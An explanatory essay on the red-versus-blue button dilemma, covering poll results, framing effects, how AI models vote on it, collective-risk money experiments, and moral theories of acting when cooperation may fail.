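Nobody's life depends on the result of a poll. The Motte post quoted a reply that predicted red would win if the danger were "salient and believable" and attributed blue's lead to "cost-free signaling". A comment under *Sawtooth Problems* similarly complains that the buttons are fake and that the question mostly gives people a chance to hold forth about cooperation.

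Wanting to look generous may explain why people defend blue in public, but it explains their votes less well, because YouGov's respondents filled in a web questionnaire and a poll on X doesn't reveal how anyone voted. The more plausible worry is that people flatter themselves. It's pleasant to believe that one would take a risk for others, and a hypothetical question lets people believe it without taking one.

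Agarwal raises the same problem with surveys in which red-pressers, on average, gave more antisocial answers to other questions. Blue-pressers may have given answers that made them look better on both sets of questions, while red-pressers answered both honestly. The surveys would then have measured honesty more than kindness, which would weaken the argument some people draw from them, that one should press blue because a world of red-pressers would be unpleasant to live in.

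Some people who say they would press blue might press red in a real vote. If everyone undecided in YouGov's poll pressed red, blue would lose once 22 per cent of those who said "blue" also pressed red. If the undecided people split in the same way as everyone else, it would take 35 per cent. For Urban's poll the figure is about 14 per cent. All of these figures are plausible. More people would die if blue lost narrowly than if it lost heavily, because more would have pressed blue. If a quarter of YouGov's blue-pressers switched to red and all the undecided chose red, 48 per cent of the voters would press blue and die.

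A real vote could also move some people towards blue. One participant in the Motte thread began with "Pick Red, obviously" and then thought about his family. His sister suspects that her husband is colour-blind, so she might press blue in case he pressed it by mistake. Her husband knows she suspects this and might press blue to save her. Their mother would certainly press blue to save her daughter. People answering an online poll in a few seconds are unlikely to work out what their relatives would do, but in a real vote that would probably be their main concern.

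Pirate Wires reports that Aella repeated the poll on Glosso, her small social media site, with a random tenth of its users. Those who chose blue would permanently lose their accounts if fewer than half of the group chose it. The results were reportedly the same as before, but the article gives no figures. An account on a small site may be worth something, but far less than a life.

The stakes were larger on the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied these choices for jackpots that averaged more than $20,000. They found cooperation surprisingly common, particularly for sums that most people would consider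 large but looked small on the show.

Stealing is weakly dominant, just as red is for a selfish player, so the show is good evidence that people will pass up a weakly dominant option when real money depends on it. It is weaker evidence that they would risk their lives. A contestant who splits when the other player steals goes home with nothing, but stealing would have led to the same result. A blue-presser in a losing minority dies, but would have survived by pressing red. Contestants may also have wanted to look trustworthy in front of the studio audience.

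### Why people press the button but stay out of the blender

YouGov changed only the colours, whereas the retellings with a blender or a raft change the whole scene. The evidence about the retellings' effect is mostly people's own accounts of changing their minds.

*Sawtooth Problems* gives the fullest of these. Its writer presses blue because they want everyone to live and expect most people to feel the same, but avoids the blender because they assume everyone else will too. The writer then imagines that 58 per cent of people stepped in, so everyone survived. They are relieved, but also astonished that so many people chose to.

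The 58 per cent that astonished the writer is Urban's own result. If the writer finds that share shocking for a blender but unremarkable for a button, they had expected far fewer people to step into the blender. According to a footnote in the essay, retelling the dilemma similarly brings out what we already believe about other people's behaviour.

A person can press blue and stay out of the blender without changing their values, if they expect different shares of people to do each. Someone who values their own life as much as five strangers' lives should press blue if they expect about 58 per cent to press it, give or take five points, because the break-even self-weight is then about 20. If they expect 20 per cent to enter the blender, give or take ten points, the chance of a tie is tiny and the break-even self-weight falls to about 0.02, so only someone who valued a stranger's life some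 45 times as highly as their own should enter.

One reason to expect such different numbers is that people make mistakes with buttons. Some press the wrong one, misread the question or can't tell the colours apart, and each of them gives others a reason to press blue. One colour-blind relative can lead a whole family to press it. Hardly anyone walks into a blender by mistake, so there are fewer people to rescue and less reason to expect rescuers. The wording also matters. Urban's text links blue with "everyone survives" and never says outright that anyone dies, whereas a blender makes readers think of death before they reach the rules.

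That last point allows a less flattering explanation, which is that the blender may simply make the danger feel real. If so, people who press blue and avoid the blender have the same forecast of what others will do in both cases, but only the blender makes them notice what they might lose. Their answer to the blender is then the better guide to what they would do with a real button. Both explanations could be partly right. A survey could separate them by asking people how many others they expect to join in, as well as what they would choose. Changed expectations would explain the different choices if the forecasts fell too, and dread would explain them if the forecasts stayed the same.

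### Is it a mistake to answer differently?

Some people think it is a mistake to answer the two stories differently, because the right choice depends on the rules and the rules are the same in both. On this view, anyone who would stay out of the blender should press red, and anyone who changes their mind because of a word such as "blender" or "KILL" has failed to think. The post that opened the Motte thread makes this argument. It concludes that almost nobody should take the blue pill, and that support for blue should be no higher than "Lizardman's constant", a joking name for the few per cent of people who will agree with anything in a survey.

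The same post then reports that 65 per cent chose blue. Someone who used the equivalence to predict the vote would have been wrong by about 60 percentage points, and so would have badly misjudged their own situation.

People who defend changing their answer when the wording changes point out that the best choice for one person depends on the rules and on what everyone else chooses. The wording may affect those choices, so it is information about the outcome. One reply in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* accepts that game theory favours red, but argues that blue is probably the rational choice once human psychology is considered, because people will be reluctant to choose an option they associate with others dying.

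The economist Thomas Schelling described the general phenomenon in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize only if a partner they couldn't consult named the same side. Although the rules favored neither side, 36 of 42 people said heads. At that rate, two people picked at random would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if each tossed a coin. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, a choice that stands out to everyone and that everyone can expect others to notice.

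Two players who ignored the labels in Schelling's game would do worse than two who followed the obvious hint. So games with identical rules don't always require the same choice, and it can be sensible to take names into account. The button dilemma has several equilibria, and a feature with no effect on the rules can determine which one the group reaches. The most noticeable option is a blue majority when the button is described as letting everyone survive, and staying away when the description involves a blender.

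Schelling's game differs from the button dilemma, however, because neither side of the coin is safer, so players have no safety reason to ignore the label. In the button dilemma, red is safe whatever anyone else does. A focal point has to be strong enough to outweigh that safety, and people who care only about their own survival should ignore it entirely. The short argument is sound for them. An egoist who presses blue but avoids the blender has made a mistake in one of those two choices.

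The short argument is also sound for someone whose expectations don't change. If a person thinks the same share of people would enter the blender as would press blue, but still answers the two questions differently, they need another justification. They might say that pressing a button marked "KILL" is worse than staying out of a blender, even if the same people die. That is a moral claim about the acts themselves, and a focal point can't support it.

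A focal point works only if everybody sees it, which defenders of the informational view sometimes overlook. If one voter in a worldwide poll with red and blue buttons privately pictures a blender, the others don't change their plans. Roko Mijic's retelling is therefore a poor reason to press red in Urban's poll, at least until it has spread widely enough to affect how people vote. The same goes for picturing the buttons as "KILL" and "PEACE" to feel better about blue. A retelling can still show a person what their answer depended on. *Sawtooth Problems* had explained the blue vote as wanting everyone to live, but the blender version showed that this couldn't be the full explanation, since the wish was the same in both cases.

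Some defenders of red reply that we should correct other people's confusion rather than adapt to it. This is good advice if the correction can reach nearly everyone before the vote, but a secret vote with no discussion gives no chance to correct anyone. A campaign that only partly succeeds could also be disastrous. If 58 of every 100 people would have pressed blue and the campaign persuades ten of them to press red, blue loses its majority and the other 48 die.

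I think the informational view has the better argument in principle, but none of these polls gave the button to one random group and the blender to another, so how far the wording changes real choices remains a guess. YouGov's result on colours is a reason to guess cautiously, since plenty of people were sure that red and blue mattered, yet changing them barely affected the total.

### What AI models choose

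In the spring of 2026, people began asking AI models the question. The company Opper runs an online poll that sends one question to many models and publishes their votes and reasons. In its *AI Roundtable Poll* of 50 models, 49 gave a usable vote and 25 chose blue. When Opper asked another list of 50 models in almost the same words, only 39 votes counted, and 20 were for blue.

Blue won both polls by the narrowest possible majority, which almost never happens in a sizeable vote. If any one model had switched from blue to red, blue would have lost, with 24 "deaths" in the larger poll or 19 in the smaller.

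The even split is weak evidence of how AI models as a group choose, because it depends on which models are on the list. The 25 blue votes include six from versions of Anthropic's Claude. Without those, red would have won by 24 to 19. Some models are on the list twice. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from Elon Musk's company xAI, each have one vote for blue and one for red. Newer models have also replaced the ones polled.

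Some models changed their answer between the two polls. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose blue in one, on the grounds that this was the best way to improve everyone's chances, and red in the other, on the grounds that its vote was very unlikely to decide anything. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, also switched from blue to red. Its second answer contains citation numbers, so it may have been repeating an argument it found online. Five versions of Claude chose blue both times.

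A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, so a single answer may not show what it usually chooses. Opper gave the standard wording twice to the same four models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families. In the first run, Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, they split two to two, with GPT-5.5 choosing blue. In the second, GPT-5.5 chose red and the split was three to one. Pirate Wires ran its own test, which it called very unscientific, and also got a two-to-two split.

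The models often get the rules wrong in their written reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose blue partly because it thought red would be dangerous if most people pressed blue, when everyone would then survive. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, calculated that a red-presser survives only if blue loses. Several models made errors in red's favour, calling it "strictly dominant", which would require red to be better in every case, though the buttons are equally safe whenever blue wins. Sonar Pro also called all-red the "unique" equilibrium, overlooking that every blue majority is also an equilibrium. The votes show what the models answered, but even a unanimous vote would be weak support for either colour.

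### Does wording change the models' answers?

The models still seem to follow the rules when the colours are swapped. When Opper made red the risky button and blue the safe one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually preferred red, switched to blue and gave the familiar argument that blue guaranteed survival. Grok did the same.

Changing the description can change the choice. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* gave five models a version in which anyone who pressed red would live, and anyone who pressed blue would die if less than half the world pressed blue. All five chose red, including Claude Opus 4.7, which had chosen blue under the standard wording in each of the polls above. The rules were essentially the same, but the text no longer mentioned that everyone survives if blue wins. GPT-5.5 objected that blue had "no stated benefit over red". A reader could work out that a blue majority also protects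 the other people who pressed blue, but could easily miss it with this wording. Pirate Wires had used nearly the same description to argue for red to its human readers.

Other versions pushed the models towards blue. In one poll, Opper asked the models to choose a button and also to choose which description of the dilemma later voters would read. Of 46 models, 42 chose blue. That is easier to defend than an ordinary blue vote, because a voter who chooses the wording can help make blue the focal point and so has some influence over the result. In another poll, Opper warned the models that a hostile experimenter would later reword the question to make their choice look foolish or unethical, whichever button they pressed. Blue got 36 of 45 votes. It isn't clear why, though the warning may have made the models think about how they would look.

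So the blue share ranged from none of five models to more than nine in ten. That range is much wider than YouGov found with new colours, but these rewordings changed far more than the colours, and the sets of models differed.

Agarwal found a different pattern when comparing models from the same family at different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. Models tended to choose blue when they answered quickly but more often moved to red when they reasoned for longer, usually through the dominance argument. Agarwal argues that a model's first training, on human writing and people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to sound cooperative, while later training on mathematics and programming teaches it to set aside the story and solve the underlying problem.

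The hypothesis that longer reasoning leads models to choose red is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Agarwal warns that the results are hard to interpret because small changes to a prompt can change the answer. He also writes for Softmax, a company that wants to train AI systems to cooperate better. In Opper's lists, some models built or labelled for reasoning chose blue (o3 and Arcee Trinity Thinking), while others chose red (Sonar Reasoning Pro and Magistral Small). Even if longer reasoning does lead to red, that wouldn't prove red correct, because a long chain of reasoning can still be poor, such as one that repeats the dominance argument but leaves out the tie.

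Proper experiments repeat each question many times and vary one thing at a time. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) made a suitable comparison, testing Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended "thinking", alongside GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It examined framing in choices between risks, where people respond differently to a loss than to an equivalent gain. The study suggests that models pick up framing effects from human language, where these effects are tied to particular kinds of story. That would fit the button and the blender well, since they have the same odds but different stories.

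*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran each of its models 30 times on standard economic games. Repeated runs of one model hardly varied, but different models behaved very differently, and the study concludes that a result from one model is no evidence about the others. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to the button dilemma, which suggests that at least some models' answers may be less stable there than in those games, so repeated runs are more important.

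The same study used the ultimatum game to test whether a model was calculating or repeating a familiar pattern. In this game, one player offers a share of a pot and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people still tend to refuse offers below about a third. The researchers changed the rules so that a player who refused received 40 points, which means a player who wants points should refuse anything less. Only one model set its limit correctly. Another, Qwen3-32B, accepted offers of 33 and 37, apparently because it applied the human rule of thumb despite the changed rules.

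The button dilemma has been widely discussed online since 2023, so a model may well have learned the popular answers and the arguments for them. A comparable test would keep the familiar wording but change the rules. For instance, if the threshold were 100 per cent, blue could never save anyone, and a model that still chose it would be repeating a learned answer.

Another question about focal points is whether AI models find the same things obvious as each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested pairs of models that had to cooperate without agreeing on a plan. In one game, a player could signal information by turning a light on or off, without the pair having agreed what the light meant, or take a penalty to reveal the information directly. GPT models chose to reveal more often when the signals were renamed "red light" and "blue light". Perhaps "on" and "off" had seemed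 to have a natural meaning that the colours lacked.

The models tended to defend whichever code they had picked as the only natural one, even when their partners had picked another. Performance got worse when the researchers told them that both players were running on the same model, though this should have helped if that model had a consistent sense of what was natural. So two copies of a model may share all their training and still disagree about what is obvious. This is a problem for an argument Claude Opus 4.7 gave when it chose blue in one of Opper's polls, that its choice was also the choice of every agent that reasons as it does.

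## What do people do when money is at stake and the danger is uncertain?

Answering a poll about buttons costs nothing, but researchers have studied a related choice with real payments, in which the members of a group must together pay enough to avert a possible loss. Each member wants the group to succeed but would rather the others paid.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard version of the game, with the rules outlined earlier for AI agents, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each group had six students, who started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what everyone had paid. If the account reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they lost the rest with a known probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent. Ten groups played at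 each level of risk.

An equal share of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if all pay €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, the groups that missed the target were right to do so if they cared only about money. They may have cared about something else too. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that a successful group's payments went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. When the risk was 90 per cent, success was worth five times as much as paying nothing, but half the groups still missed the target.

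One reason is that a group in which nobody pays is in equilibrium whatever the risk, since one person can't reach €120 alone. A group that pays exactly €120 can also be in equilibrium, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* proves that this requires each player to have paid at most €40 times the chance of loss, which is €36 at the highest risk and €4 at the lowest. Within any group, whoever pays less finishes with more, so it's tempting to wait and see whether the others will pay enough. But waiting is dangerous because six people can pay at most €24 a round, so a group that pays nothing for five rounds can succeed only if everyone pays the maximum in every remaining round.

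### Not knowing the loss and not knowing the threshold

Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) separated uncertainty about how bad the loss will be from uncertainty about how much the group must pay to prevent it.

In one experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

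In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, the loss could range from €10 to €20, the threshold could range from 100 to 200 chips, or both could vary. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

| What the players didn't know | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
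| The size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold, but not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. Of the 20 groups in the last two rows, only four contributed enough to have any chance of escaping the loss. That chance was at most 20 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

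Those groups had good reason to contribute more. If all ten people had given all their chips, they would have been safe wherever the threshold fell. Each would have spent €11 and got €10 back through the payments for chips. Instead, each person lost €15, or between €10 and €20 in the groups that also didn't know the size of the loss.

### Why nobody gives the last chip

Suppose Ana is in one of these groups. It has 149 chips, and she is deciding whether to add a €1 chip. She would get €0.05 back, so the chip would cost her €0.95.

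If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, a player's chip saves her €15, so she gives it. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of a loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, so she keeps the chip.

The other nine can make the same calculation for their own last €1 chip, and then for the one before it. If they all act on it, the total falls to 100, the most the group can reach with cheap chips alone. A total of 100 gives no protection, so a selfish player takes back the cheap chips as well.

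The group gains if Ana gives. Her chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, because each of the ten members gets €0.15 in reduced risk and €0.05 in payments. But nine tenths of that benefit goes to other people. This is an ordinary free-rider problem, which was hidden when the threshold was known because the last chip was decisive. In the earlier calculation for a shutdown, an unknown threshold would lower each person's chance of being pivotal.

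Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect. If the threshold is known and the loss is somewhere between €10 and €20, the chip that reaches the threshold still saves Ana at least €10.

The same arithmetic predicts where cooperation will break down. A chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the range in chips, so its value falls below €0.95 once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on another 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

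| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its giver | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four made themselves completely safe; the other six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided the loss |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided the loss |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None avoided the loss; one group had a 7% chance |

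The break came where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. But the theory also predicts that groups above that point will give nothing, and they gave a good deal more, so selfishness doesn't explain everything. Many people gave exactly their ten cheap chips, which looks like a compromise between generosity and thrift.

Players kept their pledges less often as the incentive to do so weakened. With a threshold of 150, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. That fell to 80 per cent with the narrowest range of possible thresholds, 55 per cent with the next and 18 per cent with the widest. In questionnaires afterwards, players facing wide ranges said they had used pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

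### When even the odds are unknown

In a real emergency, people may not have a clear range of equally likely possibilities. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tried to reproduce this uncertainty in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They used Milinski's game, but players could propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds, and those whose group missed the threshold were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money.

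When the threshold was a known €120, all ten groups reached it. A second set of groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any of 13 values, from €0 to €240. For a third set, one student went into another room before the game and spread 52 balls over the 13 values however they liked, without knowing why. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold, so nobody, including the experimenters, knew the odds. Groups paid an average of €121 with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. Only two of the ten groups with known odds paid €120, and none of those with unknown odds did.

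Comparing the groups with known odds to the €120 mark understates how well they did. The more a group pays, the less money it has left to protect, so with those odds a group maximises its average earnings by paying only €100. The groups' average payment was very close to that, though individual groups paid from €58 to €122.

It is less clear that unknown odds are worse than known ones. When the odds were unknown, results ranged from €26 in one group to €118 in another, and ten groups are too few to average out that variation. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other studies have found no significant difference.

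Under both kinds of uncertainty, a group's payments in the first round strongly predicted what it paid later. Its proposals were a poor guide, especially when the odds were unknown. The group that paid €26 in total had paid €6 in the first round, while the one that reached €118 had paid €14. Afterwards, 40 per cent of the players with unknown odds said they had paid less than they planned because others had paid little, compared with 3 per cent of those with a known threshold.

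### Does a better warning help?

If an uncertain threshold is the problem, narrowing it down should help, even late in the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using almost the same game with 240 people at an Australian university. Nine of ten groups reached the threshold when it was a known $120, compared with three of ten that paid that much when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

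Two more sets of groups began with the wide range and received a surprise warning after round five. A vague warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 had almost no effect, and four of ten groups paid $120. After a precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132, seven of ten did. The precise warning clearly raised payments, but the increase in successful groups was too small to rule out chance.

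Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for a total of about $120, or $20 each, which left an even chance of disaster. A total of $132, or $22 each, would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid the extra $2 per person.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 adults recruited online. They played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each and 25 groups per version. When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, every group reached it. When it lay somewhere between 50 and 150, 80 per cent of groups still paid at least 100, and average payments barely changed. So uncertainty did little damage when the task was fairly easy and the range was narrower than in the earlier repeated games.

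In a harder version of the task, the threshold was 150 tokens, three quarters of everything the players had. Only 64 per cent of groups reached it when they knew the exact figure, and 28 per cent paid that much when they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Other groups started with the easier range and learned halfway through that the threshold was actually close to 150. They paid much more from then on, but because they had spent half the game aiming too low, only 36 per cent reached 150 even with the most precise warning.

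### Promises between rich and poor

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) compared groups whose members had equal amounts of money with groups whose members did not. The target was again €120, and groups that missed it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it paid €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so half the group had €28 and the other half had €40 when players began choosing their own payments. In some groups, players could also announce twice how much they intended to pay.

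| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

With ten groups in each condition, none of these differences is secure on its own. The players' behaviour within groups is more convincing evidence. In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players paid extra until rich and poor players had contributed about €20 each over the whole game. In those that failed, the rich stopped at about €13 and the poor refused to make up the difference. In round four, the first in which players could choose how much to pay, rich members of successful groups paid €3.17 on average, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. Ninety per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

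The equal groups without pledges also did much better than Milinski's groups at the same 50 per cent risk, where one in ten succeeded. The forced payments may explain the difference. Once each player had been made to pay €6, paying nothing more left an average of €17, while finishing the job left €20. In Milinski's game, the two choices left the same amount on average. Getting people started may therefore help because money already spent no longer counts against carrying on, as well as by inspiring them.

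Pledges helped Tavoni's players but were nearly useless in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with wide ranges of possible thresholds. Tavoni's players knew the threshold, so anyone who believed the others' pledges had a selfish reason to keep their own. When the threshold is unknown, people who keep their pledges have to go on giving after it has stopped being in their financial interest.

### AI agents in the same game

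*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five AI models in 3,950 games using Milinski's rules. In the main test, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty. The threshold was always a known 120 units, so an equal share was 20.

| Model | Average paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
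| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Three of the models did much better than Milinski's students at reaching the target. But the students' success rose with the risk, from no groups at 10 per cent to half of them at 90, whereas the models, apart from Grok, paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. At 10 per cent they spent 20 units each to protect savings that would probably have survived anyway. Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero and a payment could not help anybody.

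A very cautious player might sensibly pay when the risk is low, but not when it is zero. The instructions partly explain the payments at zero risk. They used the terms "climate account" and "disaster", and never said what a player should want. Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. When the researchers added that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen paid much less. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its payments to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually say which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but their payments in the game hardly followed their answers.

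Qwen's groups narrowly missed a target they had been on course to meet, because their players paid 2 units in round after round and then nearly all paid nothing in the last one. One such player could make a group of reliable players fail, since a group that pays exactly enough has no margin for a shortfall. Six copies of Gemini never failed, but five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen succeeded in 11 of 30 games. The two failures among Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with a known threshold and a known loss happened in much the same way, when a single person gave far less than they had pledged.

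These results come from five fairly small or fast models, with ten games in each condition, and other models could easily behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by betraying the other whatever the other does, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play it once. With newer releases, cooperation fell across several of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. The AI players in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also always knew the threshold, so they never faced the uncertainty that led so many human groups to fail.

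### From the laboratory to a shutdown

Suppose some of the workers at a plant think a machine is dangerous, and it will stop if enough of them walk out. The experiments suggest that finding out how many people it takes to stop the machine matters more than agreeing exactly how dangerous it is. If everyone knows that the machine needs six operators out of ten, the fifth person to walk out knows that one more must follow. If nobody knows whether three would be enough or all ten must go, each worker can reasonably think that their own absence will probably change nothing. It would also help if a few people walked out early, because a costly first step persuaded players in the experiments more reliably than a proposal did.

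That advice has a limit, because uncertainty about the danger is harmless only while everyone still thinks that stopping is worth the sacrifice. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the uncertain loss ranged from €10 to €20, so it was always bad enough to justify paying. The machine, however, might be perfectly safe. Milinski's game is closer to that case, since the loss might never happen, and there the level of danger made a great difference to what groups did.

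The players also had an easier problem than the workers. They knew the rules, the deadline and usually the odds, and in the repeated games they could see what everyone had paid. Workers may disagree about all of these, and may not find out who has walked out until it's over. The players were also risking only a small windfall, which is a poor substitute for risking a job, let alone a life. Those in the experiment with the 52 balls took home €15.20 on average, and Barrett and Dannenberg set aside €20 for each player so that nobody could lose their own money.

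The players also don't represent people in general. Tavoni's experiment, the 52-ball experiment and both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments used students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The online adults, whose average age was about 40, provide some reassurance that the results aren't peculiar to students, but they were also the group in which uncertainty did the least harm when the threshold was low.

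The biggest difference from the button dilemma is who gets harmed. In these games, someone who pays nothing into the common account still shares the loss if the group fails.

The temptation to hold back also differs between Milinski's game and the buttons. In Milinski's game at 90 per cent risk, a player who pays €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds, while one who pays nothing keeps €40. If the group fails, they keep €2 and €4 on average. Most of the gain from holding back therefore comes when the others succeed. With the buttons, red has no advantage if blue wins, so the only selfish reason to press red is fear that blue will fail. A convincing promise that blue will win removes that reason. In the money game, a convincing promise that the group will succeed can make free-riding more attractive, unless each person's payment is still needed.

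Workers considering a walkout over a dangerous machine may fear that too few will join and that the employer will sack those who do. At the same time, they may hope to keep a day's pay while others stop the machine.

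## Is anyone obliged to act when acting is risky and may fail?

A worker may have a duty to join a walkout even with good reason to expect it to fail. Moral theories disagree about when such a duty exists. A story on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, is useful for comparing them because it keeps the rules of the button dilemma but takes place among people who know one another.

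The main character of *Red vs blue* is "you", whom this report again calls Ana. She belongs to Clan Auran and wants its long feud with Clan Irgentum to end. On the eve of the annual Day of Vengeance, her cousin warns her that some of the clan will attack the enemy whatever anyone else does. They include young idealists who want to wipe the enemy out and older people who still brood on past injuries. The enemy will kill them all if they march alone, but if more than half the clan marches, the enemy will run away and the whole clan will survive.

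Ana answers that it would be better to persuade the hotheads to stay home. Her cousin says it's too late, because most people have already decided. By tradition, those who will march paint their spears blue and those who will stay paint them red. The cousin is going, because a sister who lost her husband and child in the last raid is sure to go. At the end of the story, Ana is in her cellar with a spear and two boxes of paint.

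Suppose the clan has ten members, two of whom will march regardless. At least four of the other eight must join them for the march to succeed.

| Others who join the two | Total marching | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |

If every voter in the button dilemma is free to choose red, everyone survives if they all do so. The clan can't save everyone by staying at home, since two people die even if all the others stay there.

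### Doing one's best given what others do

Under act consequentialism, an act is right if no other available act would have led to a better outcome. Ana's life counts as much as anyone else's, so her self-weight is 1. She can no longer change what the others do, so only the difference made by her own choice matters. If exactly three of the other seven who have a choice decide to march, she is pivotal and would save five people by going. If fewer than three march and she goes too, she would die without saving anyone.

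Her duty therefore depends on how likely she thinks the others are to march. If she thinks each of the seven has a 50 per cent chance of marching, then marching saves 1.4 people on average and has a 23 per cent chance of killing her, so she should march. If she thinks each has only a 10 per cent chance, marching saves about 0.1 people on average and will almost certainly kill her, so she should stay.

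In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) showed that everyone in a group can act rightly by this standard while the group does badly. He imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth nothing. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the best he could, since pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0, but if both had pushed, they would have had 10.

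The clan can go wrong in the same way. If all eight stay at home, each of them has acted rightly, because one more marcher would only have meant a third death. But two people die, and four more marchers would have saved them. This can happen in a button dilemma only if some people will press blue whatever happens, because otherwise an all-red vote gives the best outcome.

One reply is that sensible, well-meaning people would obviously aim for the 10, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie said much the same about a similar example. Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but denies that act consequentialism makes this obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

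Under his remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then plays their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Ana finds three others who are willing, all four should march. If she finds only two, and nobody else will go, all three should stay at home, because a march of five would end in five deaths. Regan calls a theory "adaptable" if the people who follow it, however many they are, always achieve the best result open to them as a group. He argues that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can be adaptable, so people have to look for partners before choosing an act.

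The cousin comes too late to ask around, and people in a secret worldwide vote have no way to do it. Workers considering a walkout usually do have time, so Regan's theory supports a duty for them to ask around first, which is a much smaller sacrifice than walking out alone.

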